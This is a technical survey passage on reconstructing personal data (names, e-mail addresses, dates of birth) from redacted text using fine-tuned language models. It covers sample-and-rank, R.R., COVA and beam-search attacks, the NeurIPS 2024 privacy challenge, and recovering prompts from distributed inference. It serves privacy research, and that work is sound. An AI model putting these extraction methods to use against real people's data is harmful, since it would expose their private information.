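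Later papers use these terms differently. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, study "targeted" reconstruction, which starts from a person's name and looks for that person's date of birth, city or e-mail address. They class the attacks of Lukas and colleagues as untargeted. They also score a candidate by its probability after the prefix, $\Pr(C \mid S_0)$, with no term for a suffix. Two papers can therefore report "reconstruction" rates for quite different tasks.

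### The blank as a constraint

The method of Anderson and colleagues works with any constraint that an automaton can check. To fill a blank in a known sentence, the constraint permits only texts made up of the prefix, any span of the right kind, and the suffix, in that order.

In the invented sentence "Ring Ada on extension ____ after six", the blank is a four-digit extension, and each digit and each word counts as one token. The search starts from the prefix "Ring Ada on extension", so the automaton only has to cover the four digits and "after six".

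| State | What the text contains after the prefix | Permitted next token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | that number of digits | any digit |
| 4 | four digits | "after" |
| 5 | four digits and "after" | "six" |
| 6 | the whole sentence | end of text |

All hypotheses are in the same state at each step. After two steps, for example, every hypothesis has two digits and is in state 2. If the search keeps a separate beam for each state, only one beam contains hypotheses at any time, so the method becomes an ordinary beam search that skips forbidden tokens.

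Separate beams do help when the length can vary. If some extensions have three digits, then after four steps one hypothesis might read "417 after" and another "4170". These are in different states, so the search keeps both, and a short extension doesn't have to compete with a longer one that is still incomplete.

They don't help choose between 4170 and 4171, however. Both have the required form, so they share a state, and the search ranks them by probability alone. Giving each possible extension its own state would prevent this, but the search would then score all 10,000 of them, and far more for names.

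Names also have no fixed form that an automaton can check, unlike e-mail addresses, which have an @ sign and a domain. Almost any string of letters could be a surname, and some surnames, such as "Reed", are also ordinary words. A list of names would solve this only if it included the right one, and using such a list would bring the task close to inference. Lukas and colleagues instead use a named-entity recogniser, a program that marks names in finished text based on the surrounding words.

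### Why the suffix comes too late

The chain rule splits the probability of the completed sentence into three factors:

$$\Pr(S_0\,C\,S_1) = \Pr(S_0)\cdot\Pr(C \mid S_0)\cdot\Pr(S_1 \mid S_0\,C)$$

The first factor is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The second is the probability of the span given the prefix, and the third is the probability of the suffix given the prefix and the span. A left-to-right model can calculate the third factor only after the search has chosen a span.

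Suppose A and B are two names of one token each, with these invented probabilities:

| Name | Probability after the prefix | Probability of the suffix after that name | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

The whole sentence is more than three times as probable with B as with A. But a beam search of width 1 keeps A, because 0.30 is more than 0.05, and discards B before the model reaches "was admitted". The suffix then greatly lowers A's score, but no other hypothesis is left to replace it.

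A wide enough beam keeps B. Probabilities add up to at most 1, so no more than 20 names can have a probability of 0.05 or higher, and a beam of width 20 is certain to include B. After the name, each hypothesis has only one permitted continuation, so the search can carry all 20 to the end of the sentence. But the patient's name may have a probability of just 0.00001 after "On 4 May". The beam must then have a width of at least 100,000 to be certain of keeping the name, although a narrower one may keep it.

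Papay and Klinger's correction to grid beam search doesn't help here. It subtracts a penalty based on the average probabilities of the required words still to come, and these words are the same for A and B, so both scores would drop by the same amount. The candidates differ in how likely each makes the suffix, and measuring this requires running the model on each one.

The suffix matters most when the model has memorised the record, because the right name may then make the rest of the sentence far more likely than a wrong name does. A suffix that fits every name equally well, such as a full stop, does not change the ranking.

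Lukas and colleagues compared their own attack, which ranks candidate names using the whole sentence, with an older one that uses only the prefix and decodes greedily. They call the older one the TAB attack, after the key that accepts a suggestion on a predictive keyboard. Both attacks targeted GPT-2 Large, fine-tuned on private text. On court records, the TAB attack recovered 5.81% of names and the whole-sentence attack recovered 18.27%. On e-mails from the energy company Enron, where a name often has little text before it, the figures were 1.75% and 12.68%. The whole-sentence attack also considers 64 candidates instead of one, so the suffix may not account for the whole difference.

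Accuracy in the inference tests fell slightly when the text around the blank was very long, probably because the model memorises less per token in long records.

### Changing one word at a time

Lukas and colleagues call the search for the best span an instance of constrained beam search, using the term loosely for the problem of finding the most probable text that satisfies a constraint. Their attack samples candidate names and ranks them. It uses neither constrained beam search nor the method in the paper they cite for it, *CGMH* (Miao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018). That method generates constrained text with Metropolis–Hastings sampling, which makes random changes to a complete text and has no beam. *CGMH* describes Anderson and colleagues' constrained beam search as a separate line of work, and Papay and Klinger likewise list CGMH among the alternatives to beam search.

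CGMH is still a reasonable way to approach a blank, because it always works on a whole sentence and the suffix counts from the start. It goes through these steps:

1. It starts with a complete text, or with just the required words.
2. It picks a random position and proposes to replace, insert or delete a word there.
3. It compares the probability of the new text with that of the old one and accepts or rejects the change.
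4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 many times.

If $x$ is the current text and $x'$ the proposed one, the probability of accepting the change is

$$A(x' \mid x) = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{\pi(x')\,g(x \mid x')}{\pi(x)\,g(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

$\pi(x)$ is the language model's probability of the text $x$ if $x$ satisfies the constraint, and zero otherwise. $g(x' \mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $x'$ when the current text is $x$. Including it corrects for changes that the program proposes more often in one direction than in the other.

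For a blank, CGMH's constraint would be that the text begins with the prefix and ends with the suffix, so only the words in between could change. Suppose the current name is A, CGMH is as likely to propose B from A as A from B, and the sentence with B is 3.3 times as probable. CGMH then always accepts a change to B, and accepts a change back to A with a probability of 0.3. Over a long run, it spends about 3.3 times as many steps on B as on A. Unlike beam search, which can't return to a name it has discarded, CGMH can reach B from a bad start.

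Testing every word in the vocabulary as a replacement would take too long. Miao and colleagues therefore use a second model that reads from right to left. The left-to-right model shows which words fit the text before the position, and the right-to-left model shows which fit the text after it. The program discards words that are improbable under either model and scores the remaining ones in the full sentence.

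Insertions and deletions let the length of the span change. Gibbs sampling, a related method, only replaces words, so it can't change the length. But the length changes slowly. In one paraphrasing test, the program accepted 9.2% of insertions and 5.1% of deletions.

Miao and colleagues also had volunteers rate the fluency of sentences generated to include required words, on a scale from 0 to 1. With one required word, CGMH scored 0.45 and grid beam search 0.32; with four, the scores were 0.65 and 0.55. Many sentences are acceptable in this task, so we can't tell from these scores how often CGMH would find one particular name.

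A search that changes one word at a time can also get stuck, as *Language Generation via Combinatorial Constraint Satisfaction* (2020) points out. To get from "Tom Vane" to "Iris Cole" by replacing words, the program has to pass through "Iris Vane" or "Tom Cole". If each of these is a thousand times less probable than "Tom Vane", the program makes the first move only about once in a thousand attempts. The problem is worse for names that split into several tokens, because the intermediate texts may not contain a name, and a strict constraint rejects them.

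### Searching from both ends

Beam search can use the suffix if a second model reads the sentence backwards. Sun, Lee and Batra (2017) developed such a method in *Bidirectional Beam Search* to fill blanks in image captions. They note that ordinary beam search makes the best choice at each step only if every continuation is equally likely, which is false for a blank because the text after it is already known. For their example caption, "A man on ____ how to ski", a left-to-right search produces the ungrammatical phrase "with a how to".

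Their method first fills the blank with an ordinary beam search and keeps several complete versions. It then goes through the blank from left to right and chooses each token again. At each position, it combines every left part in the beam with every possible token and every right part from the previous round. The score of a combination is proportional to

$$P(\text{left})\cdot P(y \mid \text{left})\cdot P(y \mid \text{right})\cdot P(\text{right})$$

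where $y$ is the token being chosen. The left-to-right model supplies the first two factors and the right-to-left model the other two. The search keeps the best combinations, up to the beam width, and then does the same from right to left. The results usually settle after one or two rounds in both directions.

In the example with A and B, the right-to-left model would have processed "was admitted to Eastmoor with a broken wrist" before the search chose a name, so B could rank above A in time. The formula is an approximation because it assumes the left part affects the right part only through the token between them.

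The method had a BLEU score of 72.0 when the middle quarter of each caption was missing, compared with 66.1 for left-to-right beam search. With half missing, the scores were 40.8 and 34.5. These scores are inflated because BLEU also counts the known words around the blank.

These tests gave the program the number of missing words. Without that number, Sun and colleagues searched each length in a plausible range and took the most probable result. The score with a quarter of the words missing fell to 61.4. They report that unknown length makes every method worse, but the score with half missing rose to 45.4, so the caption results don't clearly show how much knowing the length helps.

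The main obstacle to recovering private text this way is the need for a second, right-to-left model, because an attacker usually has access only to a left-to-right one. A right-to-left model trained on public text could indicate what sort of name comes before "was admitted", but it can't have memorised the patient's name because it wasn't trained on the hospital's records.

### Models that read both sides

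Masked language models use the text on both sides of a blank directly. Developers train them to predict hidden tokens in a text from all the visible ones. BERT, the best-known model of this kind, can rank every possible one-token name for a blank in a single forward pass. Lukas and colleagues point out that this training task is the same as reconstruction and describe their own attack as a way of imitating it with GPT-2.

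Spans of several tokens are harder to recover. Suppose a blank of two tokens has three possible answers: "Iris Cole" with a probability of 0.45, "Tom Vane" with 0.30 and "Tom Reed" with 0.25. The most probable first token is "Tom", at 0.55, and the most probable second token is "Cole", at 0.45. A program that fills both masks at once with their top tokens produces "Tom Cole", which isn't one of the answers. Filling the masks from left to right with the top token each time gives "Tom Vane", which is less probable than "Iris Cole".

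Wang and Asokan report that none of the earlier attempts to recover PII by filling blanks with BERT models trained on clinical and general text worked reliably.

Diffusion language models, a newer kind of masked model, leak more. They generate text by starting with a row of masks and filling them in over several steps, in any order. Wang and Asokan trained two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, on 10,000 Enron e-mails, then masked only an e-mail address or telephone number in each passage. The models recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as many of these addresses and numbers as when given only the text before them.

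Part of this gain may come from the larger amount of visible text, but a separate test on general text kept that amount constant by giving the models 50 tokens of each 100-token passage. The models exactly reproduced up to three times as many passages when those tokens were split between the two ends as when all 50 came from the start.

LLaDA-8B recovered 40.5% of e-mail addresses when given the full context. Llama 2, a left-to-right model of similar size, recovered 35.9% from the prefix alone with greedy decoding. But Llama 2 recovered more than LLaDA when the attack sampled candidates and also used the suffix to rank them. A left-to-right model can therefore leak more than one that uses context from both sides, provided the attack finds good candidates.

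*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* reports that diffusion models reproduce training text verbatim more often when they fill fewer tokens at each step. This takes more forward passes, but the model can then condition each new token on more of the text already filled in.

All these masked models still require the length of the blank as input. Wang and Asokan replaced each missing token with its own mask, which reveals the exact length, and they describe the result as an upper bound for an attacker with as much information as possible. A redacted document usually has one mark for a name of any length, so the attacker would have to try one mask, two masks, three masks and so on, then compare the results. The scores aren't on a common scale, because the model's probabilities add up to 1 at each mask, however many masks there are. A one-token name with a score of 0.4 isn't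 necessarily a better answer than a three-token name with a score of 0.1. A left-to-right model avoids this problem because it assigns a probability to the complete sentence whatever the length of the name, although longer names still tend to score lower.

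## Attacks that sample candidate spans and rank them

Lukas and colleagues use the model under attack to sample many continuations of the text before the blank. They collect candidate names from these continuations and pick the name that gives the whole sentence the best score.

### The published algorithm

Suppose the invented hospital note has two blanks, "On 4 May ____ was admitted to ____ with a broken wrist", and the target is the patient's name. The attack has five steps:

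1. A public masked language model (RoBERTa, a relative of BERT) fills every blank except the target. The second blank might become "hospital".
2. The fine-tuned model continues the text before the target, "On 4 May", many times over, using top-k sampling.
3. A named-entity recogniser marks the names in these continuations. They become the candidate set.
4. The program inserts each candidate into the target blank and computes the perplexity of the whole sentence under the fine-tuned model.
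5. It returns the candidate with the lowest perplexity.

Step 1 fills each blank with a single token, so it usually can't restore a full name. It only gives the fine-tuned model a readable sentence to score.

In step 3, a name counts even if it doesn't directly follow the prefix. A continuation such as "On 4 May the ward sister called Tom Vane" adds "Tom Vane" to the list. This helps because many continuations don't start with a name. But the suffix isn't used until step 4, so the broken wrist doesn't affect which names get onto the list.

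In the inference game the attacker already has a list, so the program skips steps 2 and 3.

### Perplexity can choose a different name

The stated goal is the most probable sentence, but step 5 looks for the lowest perplexity, which can favour a different name when the candidates differ in length. Suppose the sentence has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −60 with one name, and 23 tokens and a log-probability of −66 with a longer name. The perplexities are

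$$\exp(60/20) \approx 20.1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \exp(66/23) \approx 17.6$$

The sentence with the shorter name is about 400 times as probable ($e^{6}$), but the attack returns the longer name because that sentence has a higher average log-probability per token. The three extra tokens lower the total log-probability by 6, or 2 each, while the tokens of the shorter sentence lower it by an average of 3 each.

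When candidates are ranked by their average negative log-probability per token, a longer name ranks above a shorter one if the tokens it adds have a lower average than the sentence with the shorter name. This favours long names whose later tokens are easy to predict from the earlier ones, such as a rare surname that splits into several tokens. Ranking by total probability favours shorter names instead, and Lukas and colleagues don't compare the two methods.

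### Results on GPT-2

Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to about 1.6 billion parameters, on three collections of text: 118,161 passages from court cases, a large sample of the Enron e-mails, and 78,794 online reviews of healthcare facilities such as dentists. They then tried to recover people's names, with 64 candidates for each blank. The table shows the share of names recovered from models trained without a defence.

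| Text | Attack | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court cases | Prefix only (TAB) | 0.78% | 1.21% | 5.81% | 4.30% |
| Court cases | Sample and rank | 2.25% | 3.36% | 18.27% | 13.11% |
| Enron e-mails | Prefix only (TAB) | 0.59% | 0.67% | 1.75% | 2.19% |
| Enron e-mails | Sample and rank | 6.29% | 7.26% | 12.68% | 15.25% |
| Health reviews | Prefix only (TAB) | 0.33% | 0.37% | 0.65% | 1.99% |
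| Health reviews | Sample and rank | 0.42% | 1.31% | 1.69% | 6.40% |

Sampling and ranking did better in every case, by a factor of almost 11 for the medium model on Enron but only slightly for the small model on health reviews. Larger models usually leaked more, but on court cases both attacks recovered fewer names from the XL model than from the Large one.

The health reviews leaked least. Reviewers mostly use only a first name or a doctor's surname, and each writes in their own style. Lukas and colleagues suggest that court records and business e-mails probably leak more because they repeat the same names in similarly built sentences. A name occurs about five times on average in the court records and almost twelve times in the e-mails. The counts in the court records are very uneven, though, with at least 90% of names occurring fewer than three times.

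Inference was much easier. When GPT-2 Large had to choose among 100 names, it filled in 70% of the blanks correctly in court cases, 50% in Enron e-mails and 28% in health reviews. With 500 names, the rates fell to 51%, 34% and 16%.

Some of the randomly drawn names, such as a man's name before "her wrist", are easy to reject because they can't fit the sentence. The wrong candidates in a reconstruction attack tend to be more plausible because they come from the model's own continuations.

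### When the right name is not on the list

On Enron, the attack chose the right name about 70% of the time when that name was among the candidates. Overall, it recovered 12.68% of names from GPT-2 Large and 15.25% from GPT-2 XL, so the candidates must have included the right name for only about a fifth of the blanks. Even perfect ranking would therefore have raised the success rate to only about 20%.

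Sampling from a short prefix puts common names on the candidate list but misses most rare ones, even if the rest of the e-mail would make the rare name the obvious choice. An Enron e-mail often greets its recipient in the first line, before the writer has said anything that would identify them. A name with a 0.05 probability of appearing in one continuation has a 96% chance of appearing in at least one of 64. That chance falls to 47% for a probability of 0.01 and 6% for 0.001.

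The 70% also slightly overstates how well the ranking works, because it covers only blanks for which the model had already produced the right name from the prefix, which are the easier ones. In the inference test on Enron, where the right name was always on the list, GPT-2 Large chose it only half the time.

Lukas and colleagues suggest that taking the suffix into account when sampling candidates could improve the attack further. Researchers later tried this on newer models.

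### Letting the model read the suffix first

*R.R.*, short for "recollect and rank", relies on the ability of newer models to follow instructions. The attacker gives the model the whole masked text and asks it to reproduce the text with the blanks filled in. The model still writes from left to right, but when it writes the patient's name, it has already read about the broken wrist in the masked copy. The program repeats this many times and collects the names, dates and places the model puts in the blanks.

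It then ranks them with the help of a reference model, which is the public model from which the victim started before its private fine-tuning. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the average negative log-probability per token under the fine-tuned model and $\mathcal{L}_r$ is the same average under the reference model, the program picks the candidate with the lowest value of

$$\frac{\mathcal{L} - (\mathcal{L}_r + b)}{\mathcal{L}_r + b}$$

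where $b$ is a positive constant. With $b$ at zero, the formula measures how far fine-tuning lowered the loss in proportion to where it began. With a very large $b$, the ranking is the same as by $\mathcal{L}$ alone.

Suppose name A has a loss of 2.0 under the fine-tuned model and 2.2 under the reference model, and name B has losses of 2.1 and 3.0. Ranking by $\mathcal{L}$ puts A first. The formula with a small $b$ ranks B first, because B's loss fell by 30% while A was already a good fit before fine-tuning. The averages exclude the text before the blank because the choice of candidate doesn't affect its probability.

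*R.R.* tested this on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and ran the older attacks on the same models for comparison. The table shows the share of blanks filled correctly with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Candidates and ranking | Court cases | Enron e-mails | Synthetic texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One continuation of the prefix (TAB) | 13.51% | 19.00% | 8.30% |
| Sampled from the prefix, ranked by perplexity | 13.19% | 19.14% | 11.68% |
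| Recollection, ranked by average loss over the whole text | 25.42% | 31.51% | 27.89% |
| Recollection, ranked with the reference model | 25.68% | 33.31% | 28.93% |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the two middle rows use the same ranking rule and differ only in where the candidates come from. Better candidates nearly doubled the success rate on court cases, while the more complex ranking added less than a point on court cases and at most two points elsewhere. This is consistent with the Enron results for GPT-2. Across all four models, the complete method recovered between 1.7 and 3.1 times as many blanks as sampling from the prefix.

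Sampling from the prefix has a much smaller advantage over the TAB attack here. On court cases and e-mails the two are practically equal, whereas with GPT-2 Large they differed by a factor of 3 to 7. *R.R.* found that repeated sampling from the prefix soon stopped producing new candidates, which left few to rank, while recollection was still producing new ones after 50 attempts.

Ranking by the plain difference $\mathcal{L} - \mathcal{L}_r$ between the fine-tuned and reference models lowered the success rate on court cases to 19.73%. A name that is very unlikely under the reference model has a lot of room to improve, so it can show a large difference and still be a poor fit.

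The percentages aren't comparable with those for GPT-2. *R.R.* counts dates, places and organisations as well as names, and accepts an answer that contains the right span along with other words. Places scored higher than names, probably because there are fewer of them and big cities are easy to guess. The fine-tuning sets were also far smaller, at 4,000 court passages and 4,000 e-mails. Most important, *R.R.* doesn't report how many blanks the public models could have filled before fine-tuning.

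### Personal details in fine-tuning conversations

Furukawa and Oprea did measure this, in a May 2026 study of supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a model on example questions and answers. They took medical and legal questions that people had posted online, gave each author an invented identity, and added turns in which the assistant used the invented details, for example to draft an e-mail to a doctor. Because the details are invented, the model can't have learned any particular link between a person and a detail in its earlier training.

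The COVA attack looks for a named person's city, e-mail address or date of birth. It builds candidates token by token and lets the pool of unfinished ones grow before it discards any. An answer with an unlikely first token can therefore stay in the pool longer than it would in a beam of fixed width, which gives likelier later tokens a chance to raise its rank. The search ends when no unfinished candidate can rank above the lowest-ranked finished one it has kept.

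COVA scores candidates by total log-probability, so it avoids the averaging problem. For cities and dates of birth, it then re-ranks the best candidates by

$$\log \Pr(C \mid P_t) - \log \Pr(C \mid P_g)$$

where $P_t$ is a prefix about the target person and $P_g$ is a generic one that names only the type of detail. Suppose a large city has a probability of 0.10 after the target prefix and 0.08 after the generic one, and a small town has 0.02 and 0.001. The large city is more probable, but information about the person raised its probability by only a quarter. It raised the town's twentyfold, so the town ranks first. Unlike the formula in *R.R.*, this one doesn't require access to the model from before fine-tuning.

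The main tests used Qwen2.5 7B. When the attacker had the medical record with the personal details removed, the right city was among the first 50 answers in 23.5% of attempts with COVA, 16.5% with a beam search of width 100 and 9.1% with top-k sampling, so the choice of candidates matters here too. But 50 answers is a generous allowance. Within the first five, the rates were 3.7%, 2.6% and 1.4%.

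Furukawa and Oprea then ran COVA on the same model before fine-tuning. Averaged over people, the share of details found within 50 answers changed as follows:

| Detail (medical records) | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| City | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| E-mail address | 9.0% | 20.8% |
| Date of birth | 0% | 2.6% |

The analysis had already excluded New York and Los Angeles, which the model guessed for nearly everyone. Even so, more than a third of the successes with cities and e-mail addresses would have been possible without the private data. A leakage rate can be badly inflated if it isn't compared with the success rate possible without that data.

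The effect of fine-tuning generally grew with model size. With a two-sentence summary of the person's problem, the share of e-mail addresses among the first five answers fell by 0.6 percentage points for the 3-billion-parameter model but rose by 4.8 for the 7-billion one and 13.8 for the 14-billion one.

They also attacked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they could reach only through an interface. The interface returns probabilities for only the top 20 tokens at each step and can't score candidates that the attacker supplies, so the search used those tokens and skipped the re-ranking. Given only the person's name, the attack found 5.5% of e-mail addresses within 50 answers before fine-tuning and 13.2% after.

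### Right answers without memory

When the surrounding text gives enough clues to a name, a model can infer the name without having memorized the record. The harm to the person named may be the same either way, but the difference matters to the developer because removing the record from the training data helps only if the model relied on it.

Lukas and colleagues exclude the cases that the public model already got right, which they call baseline leakage. This correction can remove too much. If the private data contains a famous person's diagnosis, a public model may guess the name, and the case is excluded even though the diagnosis was secret. The same can happen to a private person with a celebrity's name.

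It can also remove too little. Suppose an e-mail begins with a blank and ends with the address tvane@example.org. The public model might rank "Tim Vane" first and "Tom Vane" second. Fine-tuning on thousands of e-mails from the same company could teach the model that a Tom Vane works there. The fine-tuned model would then fill the blank correctly even if this e-mail had not been in the training data. In that case, the company's data has still leaked, but the model has not memorised the e-mail.

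Addresses in the Enron e-mails are especially easy to guess. Many studies use a list of 3,333 people and their addresses from these e-mails to test whether a model can produce the address that belongs to a name. In *PII-Scope*, a benchmark for such attacks, Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2024) found that the 3,333 addresses share only 404 domains, and that the 30 most common domains cover about 45% of the people. The part before the @ sign usually follows one of a few patterns, so anyone who knows the domain can often guess the rest. The benchmark keeps one person per domain and drops those with unclear names, which leaves 308 people for the tests and 64 whose details the attacker may know.

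Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-J on this stricter set in the published version of *PII-Scope*. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, and its original training data included the Enron e-mails. When the prompt was a fixed phrase containing only the person's name, the model produced the right address for 0.3% to 3.9% of people, depending on the phrase. The best phrase imitated the header of a forwarded e-mail. When the prompt was instead the real text before the address, the rate rose from 1.0% with the last 5 tokens to 8.1% with 25 and about 21% with 150. These figures are for a single query per person, and repeated queries raised extraction rates up to fivefold.

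A longer prefix may help the model recall the e-mail, but it also contains more clues to the address. Nakka and colleagues give an example prefix that is an e-mail signature with the sender's name and employer. A reader who had never seen the message could guess much of the address from those details.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much of the answer the prompt gives away. They take the longest run of characters that the prompt and the answer have in common and divide its length by the length of the answer:

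$$c(s,p) = \frac{\text{length of the longest common run of } s \text{ and } p}{\text{length of } s}$$

Here $s$ is the answer and $p$ the prompt. If the prompt contains the invented fax number 5550142 and the answer is the telephone number 5550143, they share six of seven digits and the overlap is 0.86. (The full method adjusts this for the format of e-mail addresses and telephone numbers.)

Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models on e-mail addresses and telephone numbers in 32 languages, giving each model the 100 tokens before the missing item. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, reproduced 1.08% of the e-mail addresses and 0.23% of the telephone numbers. The average overlap was 0.90 for correct e-mail addresses and 0.50 for incorrect ones. For telephone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Among e-mail addresses with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate was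 close to zero. Many of the correct telephone numbers came from prompts that already contained a fax number or extension differing by a digit or two.

They also found that the model assigned higher probabilities to answers with more overlap, and that this relationship was much the same for training text and unseen text. In an attack that ranks by perplexity, a low perplexity may therefore mean only that the sentence repeats itself.

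The overlap test is so strict that it can miss real memorisation. A model may have memorised that Tom Vane's address is tom.vane@example.org, but the test excludes this case because the address can be guessed from the name. The near-zero rates show that these models rarely reproduce addresses and numbers that nobody could guess, but the models may still have memorised some of the high-overlap ones they got right.

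Luo and colleagues also studied only the models' original training on a vast crawl of web pages, not fine-tuning on a small private collection. Nakka and colleagues report that fine-tuned models leak more than models that have not been fine-tuned, so the low rates may not apply to the attacks in this section.

The reconstruction game also removes some clues, because e-mail and web addresses in the sentence stay masked too. But the masking depends on a named-entity recogniser, which misses some items.

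Lukas and colleagues have two further results that are hard to explain by clues in the sentences alone. First, they scored each court-case sentence by how much more probable it was under the fine-tuned model than under comparison models trained on other text of the same kind. High scores are a sign of memorisation, and the attack tended to recover names from the sentences that had them. Second, when they trained GPT-2 Large on the court cases with differential privacy, the attack recovered under 1% of the names from the same sentences, compared with 18% without it. Differential privacy also makes the model somewhat worse at predicting text in general, but hardly enough to explain that drop.

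The evidence from supervised fine-tuning is less clear. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning accounts for what it could already guess, but not for what it learned about the general form of the answers. E-mail addresses depend strongly on the person's name, so part of the rise in their recovery rate could come from learning how the invented addresses are built. A date of birth can't be guessed from a name, but the medical posts often state the writer's age. Someone who knew the exact age and named 50 of the 365 possible dates would be right about 14% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the fine-tuned model, so even this small rise could come from better use of the age.

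## Attacks that run a beam search over private text

When an attack fills a blank by sampling continuations of the text before it, the samples often miss the right name. Beam search looks more systematically, because it compares continuations step by step and never repeats one. It still favours common names, so the published attacks that use it also narrow the search with something the attacker knows about the missing text.

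### Favouring the right type of span

In 2024, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted a contest in recovering PII, with one track for attacks and another for defences (Li, Hong and colleagues, *The NeurIPS 2024 LLM Privacy Challenge*, 2024). Attackers received a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on synthetic conversations, and copies of those conversations with the PII masked. Each mask was a numbered tag showing the type of item removed, such as NAME-1, and the same tag stood for the same item throughout a conversation.

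Mitsubishi Electric's entry, which Wang, Nakai and colleagues (2024), in *MEL-PETs Joint-Context Attack for the NeurIPS 2024 LLM Privacy Challenge Red Team*, describe, searches for one span that fits every place where a tag occurs. If the tag occurs $n$ times, the program cuts the conversation at each occurrence, which gives $n$ pieces of text $c_1,\dots,c_n$ that each end just before the missing item. A hypothesis $x$ of $l$ tokens then gets the score

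$$\log q(y \mid x) + \sum_{j=1}^{l} \log\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(x_j \mid c_i, x_{<j})\right]$$

The sum is an ordinary beam search score, except that each token's probability is an average over all the places. The first term is the type score, in which $q(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the span $x$ is of the required type $y$. The program gets this probability by having the attacked model classify the span as a name, a location or a date.

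Suppose a name is missing after "My name is" and again after "Nice to meet you,", and that each candidate is a single token. With invented probabilities, the scores (before taking logarithms) are:

| Candidate | After "My name is" | After "Nice to meet you," | Average | Probability of being a name | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| too | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.300 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Tom | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.051 | 0.95 | 0.048 |
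| Ada | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.060 | 0.95 | 0.057 |

Without the type score, "too" would rank first by a wide margin. Averaging over both places ranks "Ada" above "Tom", although "Tom" is more probable in the first.

Averaging also lets the attack use some of the text after a blank, because text that follows the first mention is part of the prefix for the second. But the attack doesn't use the text after the last mention, so for an item that occurs only once, it uses only the prefix.

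The type score lowers a hypothesis's rank without ruling it out, whereas the automaton and grid methods guarantee that the output meets their constraint. The program does block a few tokens outright, because the model sometimes reproduced the mask instead of a name. The type score can also lower the rank of the right answer if the mask has the wrong label, as in one conversation where "local farmers" was masked as a location.

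With several guesses per item, the attack recovered 18.989% of the items in the contest's test data and ranked fourth on the public leaderboard at the time of submission. Wang and colleagues inferred from the contest's format checker that an answer was correct if the true item appeared anywhere in its first 100 characters, so they submitted all their guesses for each item as one string. On the development data, for which they had the answers, the same version scored 21.33% with all its guesses and 10.93% with only the top one.

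Different versions did best with one guess and with many. At one beam width, making the spans two tokens longer raised the success rate of the top guess from 11.99% to 13.18% but lowered the rate for all guesses from 19.62% to 18.51%. Wang and colleagues suggest that shorter spans are more varied, while longer ones can hold a long name in full. The 100-character limit probably matters too, since fewer long guesses fit into it. Every guess had the same number of tokens, and Wang and colleagues name adjustable lengths and more varied guesses as possible improvements.

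They tried comparing the fine-tuned model's probabilities with those of the original Llama model, as *R.R.* does, but didn't get good results in the time they had. They also don't report how many items the original model could have guessed, so it's unclear how much of the 18.989% comes from memorisation.

MORSE&ARCLab finished first and a team called Amazing finished second, according to NeurIPS's *Red-Team 1st Winner* and *Red-Team 2nd Winner* (both 2024). AntTech's *Ant Group’s Morse & ARCLab Wins Both Attack and Defense Tracks* describes the winners as a joint team from the Chinese company Ant Group and Zhejiang University. Mitsubishi Electric's team won a Special Award for Practical Attack, according to its research laboratory, MERL (2024). The conference programme lists these prizes without scores, and Li and colleagues include both efficiency and accuracy among the criteria, so the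 order of the prizes doesn't show which attack recovered the most.

### Five candidates for each missing token

Text can also leak while someone is using a model. Large models need more memory than a home computer has, so some systems split a model's layers among several people's machines. The user's machine turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers), runs the first few layers and sends the resulting vectors to another machine, which runs the next layers.

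Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, study an attacker who runs one of the machines in such a framework and wants to read other people's prompts. The attacker receives one vector for every token and can send their own prompts through the system. The vectors carry the private text, so the model doesn't need to have memorised anything.

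Each vector depends on all the tokens up to its position, but mostly on the last one. When Luo, Yu and Xiao changed "dog" to "cat" in a sentence, the vector at that position changed a lot and the later ones only a little. Vectors for the same token therefore form clusters, and an attacker who knows where the clusters are can tell which token a vector stands for.

With unlimited queries and sample text similar to the prompts, an attacker can train a classifier to do this. It recovered more than 90% of tokens without any beam search. The beam search is for an attacker who has no sample text and can send only a few queries. That attack has three stages:

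1. The attacker sends every token in the vocabulary through the system at least once, in random order, and records the vectors. The program compares each vector from the private prompt with these records and accepts the nearest token if it is clearly nearer than the alternatives.
2. It trains a classifier on the recorded and accepted tokens and uses it to identify more of the prompt.
3. It fills the remaining gaps with a beam search, which may choose only from the five tokens that were nearest to each gap's vector in stage 1.

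A separate public model such as GPT-2 scores the candidates in stage 3. The accepted tokens stay in place, so the constraint is a fixed sequence with five candidates for each gap.

However, the published algorithm doesn't count the accepted tokens' log-probabilities in a hypothesis's score. Suppose the prompt is "The ____ barked", and the public model gives "cat" a probability of 0.002 after "The" and "dog" 0.001. The search chooses "cat" because the score ignores how likely "barked" is after each word. Adding the accepted tokens' log-probabilities to the score could account for this.

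The table shows the share of tokens recovered from Wikipedia text with the 36-layer version of GPT-2. The attacker had eight recorded vectors per token.

| First layer on the attacker's machine | Nearest token only | With the classifier | With the beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.6% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| 11 | 85.4% | 85.5% | 87.9% |
| 20 | 60.9% | 68.7% | 70.1% |
| 29 | 24.6% | 51.7% | 58.6% |
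| none (output of the last layer) | 4.0% | 16.5% | 20.3% |

The beam search adds at most 7 percentage points, and the gains were similar on two other collections of text. It helps most at layer 29, where the earlier stages leave many gaps but also enough correct words to guide the public model.

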